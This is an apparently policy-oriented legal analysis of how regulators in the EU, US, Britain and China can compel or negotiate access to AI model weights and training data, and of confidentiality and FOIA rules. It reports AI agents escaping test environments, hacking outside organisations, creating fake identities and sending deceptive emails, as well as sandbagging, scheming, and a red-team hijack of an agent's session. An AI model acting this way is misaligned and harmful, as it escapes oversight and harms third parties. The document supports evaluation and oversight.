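The regulation's list does not include training data. The Commission could argue that the list only gives examples and that some employees can search the training data, so evaluators should get the same tools. But the regulation implements Article 92, which concerns access to "the general-purpose AI model". A finished model runs without its training data, so a court could easily decide that the data is not part of the model. The Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to give itself a power that the act does not grant.

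Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation that providers must keep, which covers the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, and how the company cleaned and filtered them. It can also request any further information necessary to assess compliance. For example, it could ask a company to search its data for documents that describe its own safety tests and report how many it found. A demand for the whole dataset would be hard to justify as "necessary". Article 91 is also meant for checking compliance, not for investigating systemic risk in general, although the scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work. The Commission can therefore ask precise questions about the data, but it has to trust the company to run the searches honestly. The company has a reason to do so because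 it can be fined for misleading answers.

The newest and most promising route comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. It made the Commission the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A system is a product built around a model, such as ChatGPT. The new powers resemble those of a competition inspector (Future of Life Institute, *Article 75a*). Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine "books, data and other material", take copies, question staff, and call on the national police if the company obstructs them. They can also order a company to preserve data, which would stop it from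 deleting a dataset before anyone could examine it.

Article 75a also lets the AI Office use Article 74(12), the only provision that explicitly names datasets. The 2024 text gives authorities full access to the training, validation and testing data of "high-risk" AI systems, if necessary by remote connection. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and a general chatbot is not normally one of them. The AI Office does not supervise all high-risk systems. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for some high-risk uses, for law enforcement and for the courts. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary of the original proposal, reported that the office would be able to "inspect datasets" but left out the limit to high-risk systems.

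For an ordinary chatbot, inspectors would have to use their general power to examine data "relevant to the execution of their tasks". Those tasks concern the rules for AI systems, such as the ban on manipulative techniques and the duty to label AI-generated content. An inspector who suspected that a chatbot manipulated its users could make a fair case for examining the data that shaped its behaviour. An inspector looking for signs of hidden aims would have a weaker case, because the duty to control that risk comes from the rules for models. But the office may use what it finds for any purpose under the AI Act, so evidence from inspecting a chatbot could support a case about the model behind it.

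Officials can enter only premises in the EU, but the leading American developers keep much of their training data elsewhere. The office can inspect remotely only if someone at the company opens the connection.

### Duties of confidentiality

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who applies the act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it against intrusion, and must delete it once they no longer need it. A company resisting a demand for its weights would probably argue first that the authority does not strictly need them. The article also allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, so the AI Office could in principle pass its findings to AISI or CAISI under such an arrangement.

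The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation under conditions set by Regulation 2026/1755. The Commission must check each expert's security arrangements beforehand. Experts must promise confidentiality and obey the same treaty rule on professional secrecy as EU officials. The Commission may choose experts from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. The company can object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

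The rules on independence may exclude some of the best-qualified people. The Commission must consider any contract that an expert has had with the company, or with another AI provider, during at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the few organisations that know how to examine a closed model from the inside will often have learned by working for a company that the Commission supervises. Apollo and Goodfire, for example, gained their experience inside a leading developer under agreements with OpenAI.

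Confidential information gets further protection once the Commission moves towards a fine. The accused company has a right to see the evidence, some of which may come from competitors, but it receives a version without other people's business secrets. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full documents, but they may not tell the company what is in them. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, the Commission must be told.

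The European Commission may require a company that claims confidentiality to justify the claim for each document, supply a redacted version, and briefly describe what it has removed. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. In *xAI v. Bonta*, Judge Bernal likewise wanted xAI to identify a specific secret rather than make a general complaint. Even a genuine secret may lose protection if the Commission finds an "overriding interest" in disclosure, but the Commission must give the owner a week to object before it decides.

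### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission sent its first formal information requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and Article 75a adopts the same rule for AI systems. Article 91, however, requires providers to supply what the Commission asks for. In practice, the Commission seems to escalate in stages. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a request can expect another one, and then a fine.

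A European Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Many of the questions concerned copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that developers of the most advanced models also had to describe how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor its use, and how much access they give to outside evaluators. The answers about outside evaluators may help the AI Office decide what access to demand for itself.

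During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the changes each company has made since, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

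None of these accounts mentions an order for access to a model. The same newsletter describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urging the EU to proceed to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. If the formal answers contain as little information as the voluntary ones, the Commission will have grounds for an evaluation under Article 92.

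The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers the incidents at all. On a broad reading of the exemption, the AI Office could not examine a model that a company was still testing or using only internally, and alignment evaluators particularly want to see such models before anything goes wrong. The act's preamble supports a narrower reading, since it states that providers of models with systemic risk should manage that risk over the model's whole life. A company that already sells a version of the model in Europe will find the exemption harder to use than one that has released nothing. The EU's courts have not yet ruled on how far the exemption extends.

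The office's capacity may limit it as much as the law does. Mätzler notes that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. But the open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to improve its ability to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements also limit access orders. Since the 2010s, many have barred each side from forcing the other's companies to reveal their source code. Negotiators were mainly concerned that countries, especially China, might demand a foreign company's code as a condition of entering their market. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, warned in *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022) that such clauses could also restrict governments that want to hold companies accountable for their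 algorithms.

The EU's trade agreement with Britain forbids each side from requiring access to source code owned by the other side's companies. It makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities, and regulators enforcing online safety laws, if they guard against unauthorised disclosure. An order from the AI Office about a dangerous chatbot would probably fit the online safety exception. An order about a model that a company uses only internally fits less well, because the model has no online users, and the Commission would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions. The agreement gives private parties no right to rely on it in court, so a British company would have to persuade the British government to start a dispute.

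Trade agreement clauses that bar governments from demanding source code offer little help to the companies that matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and the EU has no trade agreement with the United States that contains such a clause. Weights are also probably not source code, because people write source code as readable instructions, while weights are numbers produced by training. Clauses drafted before 2020 do not mention weights, and a government could reasonably argue that it may inspect the weights even where it may not demand the program that trained them.

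Unlike the British agreement, the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada also protects algorithms expressed in source code. It lets a regulator obtain code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, again with safeguards against disclosure. This exception covers an inquiry into a particular model after an accident. It is harder to apply to a standing rule that every developer must hand over its code before selling a product, which is close to what the clause forbids.

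### Proposals and existing powers in the United States

CAISI cannot order a developer to submit a model, and the classified testing under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a mandatory testing programme in the Department of Energy for every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. On request, a developer would have to provide whatever the programme needed, which could include the model's code, training data, weights and details of its training. Nobody could release a covered model without complying. The fine for refusing would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

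Unlike Regulation 2026/1755, S. 2938 names training data. It also makes alignment an explicit subject of testing, and CAISI's mandate contains nothing comparable. The bill's testing programme would collect evidence on "scheming behavior", which the bill defines as deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding the system's true capabilities and objectives. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that pursues goals different from those its designers intended.

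The bill does little to protect the material officials collect. It does not require them to work on the company's servers where that would be enough, or to delete the weights afterwards. Section 1905 would punish an official who leaked the weights, and the Department of Energy has long guarded nuclear secrets. But a single department that held copies of every leading American model would be a major target for spies. An amendment could adopt the European rule that authorities take only what they strictly need. The bill would also conflict with the North American trade agreement if it made a Canadian developer surrender source code as a condition of release.

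The Senate sent S. 2938 to its commerce committee in September 2025, but the bill has not become law. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a milder bill in September 2026, which would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

The president might be able to order access without a new law. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 to steer industry during the Korean War, allows the president to demand reports, issue subpoenas, and inspect a company's records, premises and property where necessary to administer the act. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the act requiring developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, how they protected their weights, and the results of their safety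 tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers, and it is uncertain how much more the government could demand under it. The act refers to inspecting "property", so the government could argue that it may examine a model on the developer's machines. But the inspection has to serve the act's purpose of making sure that industry can meet the needs of national defence. Testing whether a model could help an attacker disable the power grid fits that purpose fairly well, but studying whether it flatters its users does not. The maximum penalty for refusal is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine matters little to a large company, but the prison term matters more to the executive who might serve it. Congress renews most of the act for limited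 periods, so this power can lapse.

Subpoenas are a narrower tool. CAISI cannot issue them, though committees of Congress and several agencies can. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. Such an order can produce documents, including internal test results, but it is poorly suited to an evaluation. A subpoena obtains things that already exist, such as a file of weights, while an evaluator also needs engineers who can explain how the model works and enough computing power to run it, which the agency may not have.

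Any compulsory scheme would also have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects business premises as well as homes. The standard for subpoenas is easy to meet. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a court will enforce an agency's demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. Inspections face a stricter test. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. They can get one without evidence of a particular violation if they show that they chose the site under a neutral plan. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand. The Court held that a business must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker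 before it is penalized.

Industries that the state has always regulated closely are an exception, but in *Patel* the Court counted only four (alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining, and car scrapyards), and AI development is not one of them. S. 2938 may therefore be vulnerable as written, because it provides no hearing and would fine a company that objected $1 million a day. Congress could fix this by adding a few lines that suspend the fine while a judge considers the objection. The amendment would delay an evaluator by weeks or months, which matters if the aim is to test a model before release, but it would not permanently block access to any type of evidence.

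### Britain and China

The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 British election. That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and the institute more independent of ministers. Parliament has not passed such a law. Supporters of such a law point out that a company can withdraw its cooperation just when it has something to hide. Sceptics fear that companies would share less with an institute that could punish them, or would release their models later in Britain because it is a smaller market than the EU.

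The 2024 plan would have changed little, which both sides tend to overlook. The institute's published list of needs did not include weights or training data, and a law that only made existing commitments binding would not have deepened its access. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is a better template. It lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require an online service to run a specified test and allow officials to watch the results remotely. Parliament could give AISI a similar power over AI developers, and the companies would keep custody of their weights.

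China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require any company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. During an inspection, the company must explain the source, size and type of its training data and give officials technical help. The officials must keep its business secrets confidential. The measures bring training data under state authority more explicitly than the European regulation does, but their main purpose is to control the content that models produce for the public, including political content.

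## Voluntary access agreements and their confidentiality terms

CAISI and AISI test closed models under agreements that developers choose to sign. These agreements often have two parts. A memorandum of understanding describes what the two sides intend to do and usually creates no enforceable duties. A nondisclosure agreement or a binding contract sets out what the evaluators may do with what they see. NIST has announced CAISI's agreements without publishing their text, and the confidentiality terms in AISI's agreements are not public either. Outsiders therefore depend on announcements, press reports and the companies' own accounts of finished tests.

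### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called each a memorandum of understanding. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had tested a model from each company before release and published the results, so the original terms evidently allowed some publication.

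The Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements, and on May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements allow the government to test models before and after release and to do related research. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions let evaluators test whether a model can write a working cyberattack, which an ordinary model would refuse to do. Experts from other agencies may join the tests.

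CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on models the companies had not yet released. NIST does not say how many took place before release, and it does not mention any test of a model's aims.

A government decision, rather than a contract, may be keeping CAISI's results from the public. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. If the report is right, officials could lift the pause without any company's permission.

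### What is known about weights and training data

NIST's announcement does not mention weights, activations or training data. CAISI could use a private account on the company's servers to do most of the work the announcement describes.

The companies have published more than the governments about how closely they cooperate. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released in October 2025. The companies gave evaluators documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards. CAISI and AISI attacked successive versions of the filters that screen requests to Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic changed the filters' design in response. CAISI also found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. By combining them with a trick that misled the agent, CAISI took control of a user's session in about half its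 attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. To test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, AISI received model versions trained not to refuse, along with the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations.

On Charnock and colleagues' scale, this access is roughly AL1 with parts of AL2. The evaluators tested a model's safeguards, and nothing in Whittaker's summary suggests that they examined activations or searched training data. The agreements may permit more than the companies have described, but no public evidence shows that either government has used them to audit training data.

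Custody of the weights is less clear in classified testing. The May 2026 agreements support tests "in classified environments", and a classified network normally has no connection to a company's ordinary servers, so someone must copy the weights onto it. The copy could be on a government machine, which would give the government custody, or in one of the data centres that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for classified work, where the developer might keep control of it. NIST has not said which arrangement it uses.

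### The clauses that matter

An evaluator's rights depend heavily on the purpose the agreement permits. If an agreement covers only "national security-related capabilities", CAISI can test whether a model writes malware. It can also argue for checking whether the model deliberately fails the test, since hidden ability would make the result wrong. It would struggle to justify studying whether the same model misleads users about routine office work. A company has good reason to forbid some uses, such as passing its methods to a competitor, but the agreement could list those uses and allow all other safety research. This would protect the company without excluding alignment work.

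Companies can also ask for a list of the staff who will see their secrets, each of whom signs a confidentiality undertaking. AISI already keeps such lists internally. The list makes a leak easier to trace, but waiting for approval to add someone can slow the work. If evaluators find a suspicious pattern on the third day of a ten-day test and need an interpretability specialist, a week's wait uses up most of the remaining time. A veto over names would also let a company exclude its critics. The EU's rule for outside experts, which lets the company object to an appointment but not block it, is a reasonable model.

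Government evaluators cannot easily promise to delete a company's material. The company will want them to erase everything when the test ends, but they need to keep enough to check their results later. For example, a strange answer from one model may make sense only after its successor behaves the same way. The two sides could agree to delete weights and activations but keep the questions, answers and scores. In the United States, however, the Federal Records Act forbids agencies to destroy official records except under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, and CAISI cannot waive that duty by contract. It can avoid much of the problem by leaving sensitive files on the company's machines, so that it never receives them.

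Security terms specify which machines evaluators may use, how they encrypt and log their work, and how soon they must report a breach. A company might reasonably ask an agency that takes a copy of its weights to protect them as well as the company does. CAISI, which has $10 million a year, might be unable to hold weights under that condition unless another agency supplied the secure machines.

The publication clause deserves the closest reading. A company may need a few weeks to check a draft for secrets, and that delay does the public little harm. A right to approve the draft, however, lets the company block publication. A right to review can be hard to distinguish from a right to approve, because a contract may define "confidential information" as everything the evaluator learns during the test and then let the company remove it. Suppose a draft reports that a model lied about its actions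 in 12 of 200 trials. That finding would not help a rival build a better model, but the company could delete it under the broad definition. A safer clause would limit deletions to specific secrets, give the evaluator the final decision, and allow publication if the company missed its deadline.

Works by federal employees have no copyright in the United States, so anyone may copy a CAISI report once it is public. The contract still has to specify who controls the test questions, the transcripts and any new tools. If the company owns the transcripts, CAISI may need permission to quote them. The contract should also bar the company from training on the test questions.

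A confidentiality promise also needs a remedy for leaks. American agencies generally cannot promise unlimited compensation, because the Antideficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided, but a company may still have a claim. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims held that the Air Force had broken a research agreement by disclosing a company's proprietary information. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a federal appeals court let a drug maker pursue damages after the Food and Drug Administration posted its trade secrets online. Neither case involved anything like the weights of a leading AI model, which could be worth many times CAISI's annual budget.

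Access agreements also need a clause on harm to outsiders. In July 2026, AISI gave two models internet access and switched off some of their cybersecurity safeguards for a test. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and sent deceptive emails. An agreement that covers only leaks would not settle whether the developer or the institute should pay a victim of such a test.

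### Cooperative research and development agreements

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, has firmer legal protection than a memorandum. Congress created these agreements in 1986 to help federal laboratories work with companies. Each side can contribute staff, equipment and intellectual property to a specified research project. The company may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the company. NIST counts as a federal laboratory, so it can sign a CRADA.

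The confidentiality rule, in title 15 of the United States Code, section 3710a(c)(7), has two parts. Under paragraph (A), the laboratory must not disclose any trade secret or confidential commercial information it obtains from its partner during the work. The paragraph sets no time limit. A company that let CAISI examine its weights under a CRADA would therefore have the protection of a statutory duty of confidentiality, in addition to the criminal penalties in section 1905.

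Paragraph (B) lets the laboratory's director protect new research results for up to five years, including from freedom-of-information requests, if they would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them. Because this protection is optional, a CRADA does not by itself prevent CAISI from publishing a safety finding. However, a company would try to settle the director's choice in advance by writing it into the agreement. After five years, the model would probably be out of use.

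If a CAISI employee invents a new interpretability tool during the project, the statute also gives the company the right to choose an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use, while the government keeps a free licence for itself. An agency that wants every developer to use the tool would need to define that field narrowly before work begins.

Paragraph (A) is also the kind of explicit guarantee on which Monsanto based its claim to compensation, so if a later law required CAISI to publish material received under a CRADA, the government could owe substantial compensation.

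CAISI uses CRADAs, but no public evidence shows that it uses them for its tests of leading developers' models. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced one signed in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analysing data without handing it over. NIST also used a CRADA for the research consortium it set up around the original institute, whose members included leading developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the testing arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs". NIST calls the other three "agreements". A memorandum can accompany a CRADA, so these tests may still be covered by one, but section 3710a cannot be assumed to protect them.

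### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, opened a second voluntary route for testing, led by security agencies. Section 3(b) of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the classified hacking threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two sides can jointly choose the trusted partners who receive the model next.

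Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the risk that someone with permission to see the model will steal or misuse it. The order does not define these requirements. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to study the terms before joining, because early access puts their intellectual property and their lead over competitors at risk.

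Section 3(c) bars the use of Section 3 to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. Under Section 5, the order gives nobody a right to sue the government. A developer whose secrets leaked would therefore have to rely on its own agreement or other law, not on the order's promise of "appropriate" protection.

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just over the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for AL1. But the period in the order is "up to" 30 days, so a developer could offer far fewer. Models qualify based on their hacking ability, so the framework would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its users.

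Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the measurement process but not the framework. The White House still chose to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A lawsuit now seeks the framework's release.

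Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, citing people briefed at the White House, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though it defines neither phrase clearly. It excludes models with public weights. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, so more people could leak secrets.

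Two of the reported terms matter a great deal for access, and both are ambiguous. It is unclear from the accounts whether the high-security environments belong to the government or to the developer, so custody is unresolved. The reported limits on access by "employees" are also unclear. Nolan takes the word to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the framework would restrict a company's internal use of a powerful model before outsiders had checked it. If it means government employees, the limits are an ordinary precaution against leaks.

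Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit model versions close to release. Such versions are useful for measuring what customers will be able to do with a model, but poorly suited to evaluating its alignment. An evaluator who sees only the final version cannot compare it with earlier checkpoints to see when an unwanted behavior appeared, and the company has little time left to retrain the model.

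People who otherwise disagree about regulation have criticized the secrecy. Nolan reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The White House can fairly withhold details that would help an attacker, such as where it stores the models. Standard clauses on deletion, publication and liability would barely help an attacker, so the case for keeping them secret is weaker.

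### AISI and Mythos 5.1

AISI's access is also voluntary. At the first international AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models, but they did not sign a treaty or accept a penalty for refusing. Britain has since signed memoranda with individual companies. Under the memorandum announced in December 2025, Google DeepMind and the institute will do joint research on monitoring a model's reasoning, and the company promised to share proprietary models and data for the work. This research is closer to alignment evaluation than anything in CAISI's announcements, although the promised data may not include training data.

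The weakness of these arrangements showed in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without first submitting it to AISI. The model is designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences and has relaxed safeguards. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. The Financial Times broke the story, and Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model.

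Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. The closest it came was an earlier release announcement, quoted by Jones, in which the company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the company did not respond to its questions. A British government spokesperson told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In private, British officials were more concerned, and some saw a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

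A possible explanation for the decision on Mythos 5.1 emerged two weeks later. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI their newest models, released on September 22, until American officials had reviewed them. A senior American official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". Even if that description was accurate, no report establishes that the policy led to the decision on Mythos 5.1. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the same period, so the policy was not a complete ban, though American officials may have reviewed that model first.

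The reports describe a request rather than an order, so a developer could in theory have refused. But the government had restricted exports of Anthropic's previous models in June, which made refusing riskier. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers may again share unreleased models with AISI without going against the White House's wishes.

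None of these accounts mentions a breach of contract. Either Anthropic had never promised to submit every model, or its promise had no legal force. Britain therefore lost access to an important model without any right to challenge the decision. CAISI could have passed its own findings to Britain only if its agreement with Anthropic allowed it to share them with a foreign government.

### The bargain for evaluators

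Voluntary agreements have so far produced more testing than compulsory powers. CAISI completed its 40 evaluations before the European Commission's enforcement powers began, and there is no public report of the Commission ordering access to a model since then. Companies that cooperate voluntarily also provide engineers, private tools and quick repairs, which an inspector with a legal order might struggle to get.

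Under a voluntary agreement, the evaluator accepts the company's choice of model, depth and timing. An agency that fears losing access may also hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the company. Publicity puts some pressure on companies to cooperate, as the coverage of Mythos 5.1 showed, but only if someone finds out about a refusal.

Making the promises binding would be of limited help. If a company broke a contract to provide a model, a court would normally award money for the evaluator's financial loss, and a government that missed a safety test would have almost no such loss to prove. A judge could order the company to provide access, but probably not before the release date. Better wording could still make withdrawal harder to hide. An agreement could commit the company to submit every model above a stated level of ability, require written reasons for any refusal, and let the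 evaluator announce that it had not tested a model.

Voluntary terms may also become difficult for companies to refuse. Ropes & Gray warns that a framework with wide participation can become the standard by which others judge a company's care. The Trump administration has already hardened its tone. On October 9, 2026, its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Such pressure can lead a reluctant company to sign, but it gives evaluators no enforceable right to see the weights or training data.

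## Freedom-of-information requests for material an evaluator holds

A developer that shares confidential material with a government evaluator may worry that a rival will request it from the government. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), almost anyone can request records from a federal agency without giving a reason. The agency has 20 working days to respond, and it must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the act covers it.

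Agencies often miss the deadline for answering requests. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, people filed a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple one. With delays like these, a rival who asks about a model may not get an answer until its successor is on sale.

Suppose CAISI tests a closed model for signs that it deceives its users. The evaluators examine the weights through a remote connection to the developer's servers. They save a file of activations from 1,000 test conversations on a government computer, and they copy 5,000 documents from the training data. In their unclassified final report, they conclude that the model hid a mistake in 30 of the conversations. A competitor then requests the weights, the activation file, the data sample and the report.

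### What counts as an agency record

FOIA covers only "agency records". In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a diabetes study that private researchers had carried out with federal grants. The government had the right to inspect the data and take permanent custody of it, but had never done so. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records, because an agency must actually create or obtain a document before anyone can request it under the act.

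*Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989) added a second condition, that the agency must control the document when the request arrives. Control means that the document came into the agency's possession in the course of its official work. The dispute was over copies of court rulings held by the department's tax division. The copies were agency records even though the courts had written the rulings and anyone could get them elsewhere.

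The competitor in the example would therefore probably fail to get the weights. CAISI's staff looked at them, but the file stayed on the developer's servers. Under *Forsham*, the result would be the same even if the access agreement allowed CAISI to demand a copy later. The comparison is imperfect because the officials in *Forsham* had not been working with the raw data. No court appears to have ruled on a model that officials study remotely. A requester could argue that an agency controls a file if it can run and alter it at will. But the developer can close the connection at any time, which is hard to reconcile with government control.

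Hiring a contractor could weaken this protection. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that research data held by a contractor were agency records because the agency had closely supervised the work. If CAISI paid a private laboratory to study the model and directed its work, the laboratory's files could be agency records even if CAISI never received them.

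Whatever CAISI's own staff save is much easier to request. The activation file, data sample, report, screenshots and notes are all on government computers, and the staff used them in their work. The status of temporary files that a computer stores automatically is less clear. In *Cause of Action Institute v. Office of Management and Budget* (2021), the D.C. Circuit held that officials' web browsing histories were not agency records, partly because the agencies had not used them. A developer would still be wise to prevent its software from leaving copies on visitors' machines.

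If CAISI took custody of the weights, they would probably be an agency record too. The developer could dispute this by citing *Gilmore v. Department of Energy* (1998), in which a trial court refused to treat conferencing software as a record, partly because the software revealed nothing about how the agency worked. The exemption for business secrets would give the developer a much safer argument.

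### Exemption 4 and business secrets

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, along with privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person, including a company. In its guide to the exemption, the Department of Justice explains that some appeals courts define a trade secret more narrowly under FOIA than other laws do. They require a plan, formula, process or device that is used to make a product and relates directly to its production. Weights would fit this definition fairly well. In *Center for Auto Safety v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2001), the court held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets, because they concerned the finished product and not how the manufacturer made it. If courts treat models the same way, a description of what a model does would not be a trade secret either.

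Most disputes concern the second category. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made it easier for companies to show that their information is confidential. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much money each food shop received through the federal food stamp programme. For over forty years, lower courts had generally required proof that releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court found no such requirement in the act. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

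The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. The trial court in Washington treats its absence as one factor among others, but several courts have held that a company loses its claim if the agency announced in advance that it would publish the information. Such an announcement also weakens a takings claim under *Monsanto*.

General promises of openness have less effect. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the passenger group Flyers Rights requested documents about the regulator's decision to let the aircraft fly again. Officials had promised to be transparent, but in 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the decision to withhold Boeing's technical material. An AI developer could expect its files to be withheld too if CAISI had made only general statements about openness and had promised the company to keep them private.

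The data sample in the example meets the test for confidentiality if the developer restricts access to its training data. Many of the 5,000 documents may be public web pages, but releasing them would show which pages the developer chose. CAISI could not just assume that companies keep such things private, because courts want evidence of how the particular company treats the information. In 2021 a trial court rejected companies' objections that were neither notarised nor made under penalty of perjury. The developer could not claim that a source's name was confidential if it had already named the source in the summary it published under California's AB 2013.

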